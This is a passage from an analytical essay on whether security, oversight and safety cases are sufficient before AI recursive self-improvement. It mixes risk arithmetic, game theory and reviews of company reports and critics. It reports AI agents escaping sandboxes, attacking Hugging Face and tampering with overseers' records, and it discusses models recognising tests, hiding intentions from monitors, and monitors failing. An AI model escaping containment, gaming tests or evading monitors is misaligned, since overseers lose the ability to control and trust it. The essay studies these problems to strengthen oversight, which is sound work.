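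The limits on access seem more serious. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. The commercial worry is understandable, but a self-improving system may well propose changes to the architecture, so the restriction could hide some of the decisions that matter most for RSI. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits the companies for letting evaluators in but argues that, to protect their intellectual property, they aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised.

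Redactions cause a similar problem for the public. METR's November study of research speed is the best example so far of how publication works under such terms, although McCandlish says it was separate from the embedded programme. METR published its conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but must decide how far to trust METR about it.

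How much the evaluators deserve that trust depends partly on who chooses and pays them. The companies currently choose their own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Four weeks after announcing the deal, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Even if Accenture is too large to depend on one customer, it has a reason to keep Anthropic happy, especially as each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

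Even evaluators with full access and no conflict of interest would mainly help people see and judge the research. Amodei describes their role as verifying, reporting and assessing, so the company or a government would still have to be the one to stop a training run.

### AI that helps with oversight

AI systems can read far more than people can, so companies increasingly use them as monitors. Suppose 30 of the 300,000 daily decisions from before are bad, and an AI monitor flags 90% of the bad decisions and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones. People then check everything it flags.

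| | Random 1% sample | AI monitor, then people |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that people read per day | 3,000 | About 3,030 |
| Full-time reviewers | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| Bad decisions among those they read | 0.3 on average | 27 |

With almost the same staff, the monitor sends 90 times as many bad decisions to human reviewers. On these assumptions, even a mediocre monitor would be worth having.

But the reviewers see 111 false alarms for every real one. After a few days, they may start to dismiss flags without much thought, and then the company is back to rubber-stamping. The monitor also misses three bad decisions a day. A second, equally good monitor would catch most of them if the misses were random, but two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training, will probably miss the same things. A company would do better to combine monitors from different developers, though it would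 then have to show a competitor's model its most sensitive work.

AI can also explain a complicated change in plain language, which could help with understanding, the step where extra logs help least. But the reviewer is then judging the explanation, which may not match the change. She can partly test whether it does by using the explanation to predict how the new code will behave in a case she picks herself. If the prediction fails, either the explanation is wrong or she hasn't understood it. This takes much longer than two minutes, so it is practical only for the few hundred decisions that matter most.

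### Could AI do the alignment research?

A more ambitious idea is to let AI work out how to align its successors. Alignment research would then speed up along with the rest of AI research, and people would have fewer problems to catch because the models would behave better.

There is some evidence that AI can do part of this work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated alignment research had mitigated ten target failures. This is encouraging because even a small reduction in bad behaviour leaves fewer problems for monitors and reviewers to find. But research on target failures starts with someone naming them, so it doesn't establish that AI can discover failures nobody has thought to look for.

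Failures that no one anticipates may be the more dangerous ones. Conitzer says leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. A list of target failures from 2024 might well have left out hundreds of agents attacking another company to do better on a test. Conitzer sees this as a reason to keep people involved, since they learned about these failures by watching them happen.

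*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) is pessimistic about automating alignment research. One reason for pessimism is that mistakes in alignment research are hard to notice. A bad idea for making a model more capable usually produces a weak model, which researchers discover within weeks, but a bad idea for aligning a model may produce one that behaves well in every test and badly later. Running many automated studies doesn't solve this. If a hundred studies by the same model share one mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one study, but people may find them far more convincing.

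Conitzer raises a more fundamental objection, that building a fully automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work people do. From then on, the improving AI and its alignment researcher would form one system, which would either be aligned with humanity or not, and people would have no further part in correcting it. He allows one possible exception, in which the system simulates human beings so faithfully that their judgement still counts. Nobody can do this today, and a rougher simulation would rely on a learned model of people, which would be another part of the AI that needed aligning.

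A supporter could reply that the last piece of human work doesn't have to be perfect if the AI keeps correcting the errors it inherits. Whether this works depends on how many errors each generation removes and how many it adds. Suppose the first generation inherits 100 errors. If each generation removes half the errors it inherits and adds 10, the total settles at 20. If each adds 60 instead, the total settles at 120. The AI must also recognise its errors as errors. It might well do so with a bug in its code, but an AI that has learned the wrong goal could treat that goal as correct and carefully pass it on.

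So the case for using AI in alignment research is much stronger while people still choose some of the problems and check the results, but there is a shortage of people who can do that checking. Conitzer accepts that if someone starts RSI anyway, running an automated alignment process alongside it is better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. His impression is that the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research don't feel at all ready for RSI today.

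## If safeguards are not sufficient, is it still right to strengthen them first?

Neither security nor oversight looks sufficient for full recursive self-improvement. The strictest level of security is years away, and oversight gets harder as AI does more of the work. But if safeguards are insufficient, it doesn't follow that they are pointless, as some people conclude, or that companies should strengthen them and then carry on, as others do.

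Safeguards that aren't sufficient can still make harm much less likely. But even if a safeguard is necessary, having it in place doesn't by itself make it right to run the self-improvement loop.

Safeguards being necessary doesn't mean they should come first, either. The case for starting with security is that the highest level takes years to reach, and people will want it whether they decide to race, slow down or stop, since a model is still worth stealing when its development is paused.

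### The working group's conditions

The leader of the FAR.AI working group wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with RSI. According to Conitzer, one member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others joined in after assurances that the exercise wasn't rigged. They were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled their spreadsheet with many conditions, from cybersecurity to alignment.

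If ten of these conditions must all hold, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. Making one of them certain raises this to 39%. But if any one condition has no chance of holding, work on the other nine cannot raise the overall chance above zero.

A list of achievable conditions is therefore risky. A company could meet every condition and still lack something essential that the group left out because it was too hard.

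Conitzer thinks poor cybersecurity may be reason enough not to start recursive self-improvement, but good cybersecurity wouldn't persuade him to start while people don't understand the other risks.

### What insufficient safeguards are worth

Suppose one run of the loop has a 40% chance of catastrophe from misalignment and an independent 20% chance from theft of the model. The chance of avoiding both is 60% × 80% = 48%, so the total risk is 52%. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the arguments.

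| Case | Risk from misalignment, per run | Risk from theft, per run | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards, one run | 40% | 20% | 52% |
| Better security and oversight, one run | 20% | 2% | 21.6% |
| Better security, but oversight catches nothing, one run | 40% | 2% | 41.2% |
| Better security and oversight, three runs | 20% | 2% | 51.8% |

In the second case, safeguards more than halve the risk, but 21.6% is far too high to call them sufficient. In the third, security is still worth having even though oversight fails completely. In the last, the safeguards work as well as in the second, but having them leads people to run the loop three times instead of once, which eliminates the gain.

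In the example, better security reduces the total risk less when the risk from misalignment is higher. It lowers the total by 10.8 percentage points if the risk from misalignment is 40%, by 1.8 points if that risk is 90%, and by less than 0.2 points if it is 99%. So someone who thinks misalignment is almost certain to cause a catastrophe can reasonably regard security as nearly futile, even if they accept that it stops thieves. But that belief is also an overwhelming reason not to run the loop at all.

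Real risks aren't independent. A misaligned model may help a thief, or tamper with the records that overseers rely on, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If security and oversight tend to fail together, two safeguards provide less protection than the table suggests.

### Would the company have gone ahead anyway?

The drop from 52% to 21.6% is an improvement only if the company would have run the loop even without the safeguards. If it would otherwise have waited, the safeguards have led it to take a 21.6% risk of catastrophe that it could have avoided.

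One worry is that insufficient safeguards will give false assurance. Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers a scheme in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* in which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape control. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors' decisions will rest on contested judgements, while the pressure to continue will be strong. He expects "safetywashing", in which companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

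The problem can arise even if nobody is deceived. Conitzer analyses a simple game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player that starts gains 1, and each player that starts also causes expected damage of *r* to both. What each should do depends on *r*:

| Damage *r* | Better choice for each player, whatever the other does | Result for each |
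|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | Don't start | 0 |
| 3/4 | Start | −1/2 |
| 1/4 | Start | +1/2 |

Conitzer uses these values for different opinions about how dangerous RSI is, but they can also stand for different levels of safeguards. When *r* is 3/2, a player that starts loses more than it gains, so neither starts. Suppose safeguards halve the damage to 3/4. Starting is now worthwhile for each player, so both start, and each suffers the damage from both. They end up worse off than without safeguards. Both benefit only if *r* drops below 1/2.

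This result holds only if the players understand the danger and would otherwise have held back. If they were going to start anyway, halving *r* from 3/2 to 3/4 improves each player's payoff from −2 to −1/2. AI companies today seem closer to players who would start anyway. Anthropic, for example, already had Claude leading a quarter of its AI research in August 2026, almost a year before the date by which it hopes to finish hardening its systems. For the partial automation that is already happening, safeguards probably reduce the risk more than they add to it by encouraging companies to go ahead. Full RSI is different because no company is known to have started it, and a reassuring report could persuade one to begin.

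The risk of false assurance is a good reason to separate the decision to improve monitoring from the decision to start the next training run. A company can improve its monitoring without treating the improvement as an argument for the next run. This is hard if the same executives make both decisions and want the next model, but weak monitoring would make them more cautious only if they knew how weak it was and cared.

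### The argument from careless rivals

A company may also accept that its safeguards are insufficient but argue that it should run the self-improvement loop anyway, because someone worse will if it doesn't.

In autumn 2026 this argument led to a public dispute about "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander opposed making SURA the main strategy, partly to leave room for what he called plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticizes plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes it, safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. He objects that this amounts to saying "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. He thinks the plan sounds wiser than openly nationalistic plans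 to win the AI race but is functionally the same.

Plan C isn't Alexander's first choice. In his reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

We can test the argument with the earlier numbers, a 21.6% risk of catastrophe from a careful company's run and a 52% risk from a careless rival's. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 62.4%, which is higher than if only the rival does. If the rival would otherwise be certain to go ahead, the careful company's run reduces the total risk only if it cuts the chance of the rival's run to below about 75%.

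A careful company might achieve this by being first. It could use its model to find and fix weaknesses that a careless one would exploit, or its lead could persuade governments to restrict everyone else. But its lead might also make the rival hurry. Better safeguards don't determine which of these happens, so being more careful than the rival isn't enough to justify going ahead.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company demonstrates responsible practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

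### Do safeguards take effort away from alignment?

A company has a limited number of good researchers. If they spend their time protecting weights and reviewing agents' work, they may neglect the alignment research that would make these measures less important.

In the original example, better security alone cuts the total risk from 52% to 41.2%. To achieve the same through alignment research alone, the company would have to cut the risk of misalignment from 40% to 26.5%. If the same money and people could achieve a larger cut, the company should choose alignment research. But once the risk of theft is down to 2%, even perfect security would lower the total by only another 1.2 points. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from misalignment, and most of the effort should go there. The fact that alignment research could use the same resources is therefore a good argument against spending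 on security indefinitely, but a weaker one against fixing the obvious weaknesses first.

Strengthening safeguards also doesn't have to take effort away from alignment. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of its training) by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including people who lead work on capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* adds that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure comes from Anthropic and shows little about how serious the issues were. Still, the transfer suggests that a company can expand alignment and security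 together by moving people from capabilities work.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a similar transfer as part of a pause by one leading company. The company would stop its capability research, or at least its largest training runs, and move the staff to alignment and its products instead of dismissing them. It would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to pause. The company wouldn't have to choose between safeguards and alignment, but it would have to give up some of its lead.

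Monitoring and alignment research also help each other. Researchers need to see how models misbehave before they can correct the causes, and good monitoring provides examples. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses this to explain why he wants to slow down now but thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

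### The doomed climber

A more radical objection is that safeguards may make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. They argue that you shouldn't give it to her, because a fall now would break a few bones and a later one could kill her.

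They think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will suffer a serious safety failure at some point. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
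4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues know this sounds strange, and present it as a puzzle for anyone who accepts the premises but not the conclusion.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, so the failure never comes. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires far more precision than causing damage does. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, but almost any throw can break a window.

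This reply makes it unwise to count on perfect safeguards, but the first premise can be false for another reason, which is that the climber might come down. Suppose that a failure in generation *n* does *n* units of damage and ends the process. With weak safeguards, each generation has a 50% chance of failing, and with strong safeguards a 10% chance. The expected damage then depends on when people would stop if nothing had failed by then:

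| People stop | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 generations | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| After 10 generations | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Never | 2.0 | 10.0 |

With these numbers, strong safeguards reduce the expected damage by about a third if people stop after five generations, but make it five times as large if they never stop. Safeguards start to increase the expected damage if people continue past the seventh generation. This is a strong argument against using safeguards to keep the loop going indefinitely, but not against strengthening them if people also limit how far the loop may go.

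The table assumes that the first failure ends the process. If companies carry on after each failure, strong safeguards are better however long the loop runs, because they mean fewer failures in total. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but you should clearly still save it. They accept that the overall effect of safety measures is complicated to assess if an AI catastrophe is coming anyway. They also warn that apparently safe AI may attract more funding, which would speed up development and make the catastrophe come sooner.

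Someone could still argue that an early failure is a useful warning. The breach of Hugging Face gives this some support, since Amodei names it as one of the two things that convinced him to call for a slowdown, and he might have taken longer if OpenAI had prevented the breach. But nobody died, so it wasn't a failure by the philosophers' definition. People can evidently learn from incidents far smaller than the ones the argument is about. They could learn much the same from a test in which the monitors catch the agents before they reach anyone else's systems, provided the company reports it.

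The argument also doesn't apply equally to every safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as locking your front door, which doesn't help anyone develop more dangerous burglars. They also don't object to ordinary measures to limit damage, unless these encourage faster development of more powerful AI. Protecting weights seems more like the lock than the chalk, because it keeps out thieves without making the model more capable. Oversight is more like the chalk when approval of one generation lets the company move on to the next. The ability to shut a system down resembles the handles fixed to the rock in their story, which make climbing easier but also let the climber slow her fall. They concede that handles could be a great idea.

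Even a reader who accepts the whole argument needn't want AI without safeguards. If safeguards are certain to fail, the obvious response is to stop developing the AI they are meant to control. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible policy consequences.

### Who would go ahead, and who would stop?

Amodei wrote in September that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He doesn't mean a halt to training. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

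Pachocki's position is close to this. According to Kumari, he thinks no AI company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up indefinitely at maximum speed, and he expects voluntary slowdowns to become more important until stronger shared standards exist.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, is among those who would stop building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, begins by advising anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone to "maybe stop doing that". He thinks anyone who continues needs a very good reason. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he responds to the computer scientist Boaz Barak's hope that monitoring and control can keep people in charge of increasingly capable AI. Mowshowitz argues that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a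 good way to set. The only plan he considers no worse than handing control to AI is not building superintelligent AI.

Supporters of a legal ban agree with him about stopping. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Representative Greg Casar. Sanders compares the situation to a race towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes" because slowing down a little isn't enough.

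Between Amodei and the supporters of a ban there are several positions, most of which include some safeguards:

| Who | On safeguards | On going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Strengthen them, and slow down so that they can keep up | Yes, with care |
| Pachocki | Strengthen alignment, monitoring and human oversight | Only as fast as confidence in safety allows |
| Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* | Let the pace depend on security and society's resilience | Yes; he calls a pause a "blunder" |
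| Irving | Move staff from capability research to alignment | Pause, but resume if others don't follow |
| Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* | Require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods | Pause AI research as soon as possible |
| Mowshowitz | Let evaluators in, with fuller access than they have now | No |
| Sanders and Casar | Introduce comprehensive federal rules | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until the rules exist |

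Eli Lifland, a colleague of Westover's, is the clearest example of someone who wants the safeguards but does not accept them as permission to proceed. He supports Amodei's calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and would make the waiting period longer. He also thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, although he expects the decisions to be contested. But he wants the United States to pause AI research while it tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it can without losing to China.

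Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland believes that making it very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view better safeguards at American companies can't replace an international agreement.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He writes that Amodei proposes slowing to something like 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. Westover also uses the image of a cliff, but he worries that even a driver who knows where the edge is may brake too late, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Both are objections to continuing AI development, and neither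 is a reason to keep safeguards weaker.

Some critics mainly doubt that companies will accept binding safeguards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic has so far lobbied for only one federal bill, which contained none of them. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support that bill.

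## Can anyone test whether the safeguards are sufficient?

Under the precondition view, a company that strengthens its safeguards, whether or not the law requires it to, should then test whether they are sufficient. No test can settle this for every possible AI system, but the company only needs an answer for one model in one setting. It also needs a way to judge how good that answer is.

### What a safety case contains

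To assess whether safeguards are sufficient, safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do this. The burden of proof is then on the developer, so critics don't have to show that the system is dangerous.

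A safety case has four parts. Here is an invented example for a single training run:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During this run, the model won't damage any computer outside the company's research systems. |
| Argument | To do such damage, the model would have to leave its sandbox and then act before anyone stopped it. The sandbox makes an escape unlikely, and the monitors would catch one within minutes. |
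| Evidence | Other models tried to leave the sandbox 1,000 times and failed. The monitors caught 98 of 100 staged escapes. |
| Assumptions | The new model is no better at escaping than the ones that tried. The monitors can follow its reasoning. Someone is always on call. |

A critic can attack each part separately. The claim leaves out damage inside the company, such as a spoiled dataset. The argument leaves out people the model might persuade to help it. Two missed escapes out of 100 may be too many. The assumptions are the easiest part to overlook, and they may stop being true as the model changes during training.

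### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, about two months after the company discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody planned.

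The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- Alignment training. Developers should clean up their training data and avoid rewarding models that complete a task by cheating.
- Containment. Developers should let partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and the systems around it, after a safety analysis, and then close the gaps these attacks reveal.
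- Monitoring. Developers should watch for misaligned actions while the run is under way, and keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for each training run. Any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

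Several vetoes are better than one if the reviewers think independently. If each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous run, the chance that at least one objects is 97%. But these reviewers work for the same company and read the same document. If they tend to make the same mistakes, that chance may be barely above 70%.

The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not what the finished model does inside the company. This is a large omission for RSI, because the finished model helps to build its successor. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, reports that OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do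 and what it can access.

Westover's doubt that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model still applies. For at least four reasons, the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

### A thousand clean trials

If a company tests its safeguards *n* times and they never fail, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Let each trial be independent, with a chance *p* of failure. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the usual 95% confidence level, the results rule out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore the value at which

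(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so that *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Failure rate that they still allow | Failures that this rate would mean in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand clean trials don't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. An automated laboratory might do a million runs, and at that rate 3,000 of them would be serious failures, which would be a disaster. Even that limit is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials resemble real work and differ from each other. Running the same test 1,000 times may provide little more information than running it once.

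A company can establish a much lower limit on the failure rate by testing its layers of defence separately. Suppose the sandbox and the monitors each pass 1,000 trials without a failure, so each probably fails less than 0.3% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail at once less than 9 times in a million. Showing this directly would take about 330,000 clean trials of the whole system. But if the monitors miss one in ten of the agents that escape the sandbox, the joint rate could be as high as 300 in a million. An agent capable of escaping may also be better at hiding, so the monitors have to be tested on agents that have already escaped.

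Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. OpenAI designed the system knowing about this incident, so a harder test would replay incidents from other companies that the designers had never seen.

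Companies can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. At OpenAI, teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet and cross security boundaries. These attacks aren't a random sample of ordinary work, so the rule of three doesn't apply and they can't establish a failure rate. But they are much more likely to find a serious weakness, which is usually more useful than a better estimate when failures are rare.

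### Small risks add up

Each generation needs its own check, so the chance of missing a serious flaw grows over the generations, as the chance of a breach does. If each check has an independent 2% chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one miss is 33% over 20 generations and 55% over 40. A developer that wanted to keep that chance below 5% would have to stop after two generations.

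The 2% is the chance that a generation has a serious flaw multiplied by the chance that the check misses it. For instance, the first might be one in five and the second one in ten. Better alignment lowers the first number and better testing lowers the second. Halving either brings the chance of at least one miss down to 18% over 20 generations and 33% over 40. This helps, but the chance keeps rising if the loop continues.

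The calculation also leaves out the chance that a later check finds a flaw an earlier one missed. If every later check has an even chance of finding an inherited flaw, only one flaw in eight gets past the next three. Once a flaw is found, developers can remove it, provided they can trace where it went. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as IT之家 reports them, developers should be able to identify everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

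Flaws in safeguards can take a long time to find. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). The company then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a new generation of AI arrives every three months, a flaw that lasts eleven months affects three or four generations.

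### Evidence that expires

Recursive self-improvement is meant to produce models that differ from the one people tested, whereas an airline flies the same aircraft design for years after authorities certify it. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to the way a system improves itself may invalidate earlier verification, so people also need to reassess the evaluations and safeguards for later updates. They cite research finding that even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety.

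If the next generation in the invented safety case above is better at escaping and its reasoning is harder to follow, two of the three assumptions become false. The 1,000 failed escapes and the 98 caught ones are then evidence only about the earlier model. The same problem arises when a company fixes a flaw, because the repaired system is a new one and, strictly speaking, its count of clean trials starts at zero.

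Repeating every test for every generation would be safest, but it may take longer than building the model. A faster method is to define in advance which changes to a model would leave its safety case valid. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when it argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company claimed that the assessment would also hold for future models within a specified scope. By March 2026, METR was reviewing a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6.

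A scope of this kind saves work only if the company can tell when a model falls outside it. A limit such as "no more capable than the last model at escaping" is usable if there is a good test of a model's ability to escape. "Broadly similar to the last model" is too vague, because a company in a hurry can interpret it to cover almost any model.

Changes to the improvement process itself need a different test. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which researchers start from the same version of a system and compare how it develops under the old and revised processes, with matched budgets. If only the revised branch becomes less safe, the revision probably caused the decline. The method could work well, but researchers have little experience with it. In the studies the survey covers, researchers who tested reusable improvement processes looked more at capability gains than at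 whether safety constraints held and people could still intervene.

### Tests that a model recognises

All of this evidence depends on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so if it passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

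Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds at which the run is blocked, according to The Indian Express. They also shouldn't show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning. Tracking test recognition is imperfect, since a model may recognise a test without any visible sign.

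Another remedy is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work. OpenAI now monitors its internal coding agents as well as its training runs and evaluations. If a model cuts corners far more often in real work than in tests, the tests are misleading. But a model can cause harm in real work, so this comparison is only safe while the model has few permissions and someone can undo what it does.

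### How Anthropic read its own threshold

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed a threshold it had set for how fast AI is accelerating research. The threshold doesn't measure whether safeguards are sufficient, but Anthropic had planned to have stronger safeguards by the time it was reached. If Anthropic recognized the crossing late, those safeguards would be late too.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the relevant parts of Anthropic's policy and its stock market filings. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would be two years of progress at the baseline rate. Anthropic has to compare the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has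 seen without such help. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" all this.

Three of the company's filings and two outside reviews are also part of the story. The second review is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

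| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic reports that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research is very low. |
| May | METR finds the evidence inadequate but agrees with the conclusion. |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that it hasn't crossed the threshold. |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
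| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 5 November | METR calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold. |

In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk because of evidence beyond the company's report, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, which even counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its method couldn't be trusted to give the right answer next time. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators, meaning signs that appear before the acceleration does.

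By August, as ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic had less confidence in its own assessment. Its best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them.

METR then compared the public report with the private version. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes it as finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Brinsa adds that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

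People who had studied the evidence disagreed about what it meant. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not yet done so in July. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have settled this, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, while METR's own estimate of the speed-up in October could plausibly have been anything from 1.3 to 3.

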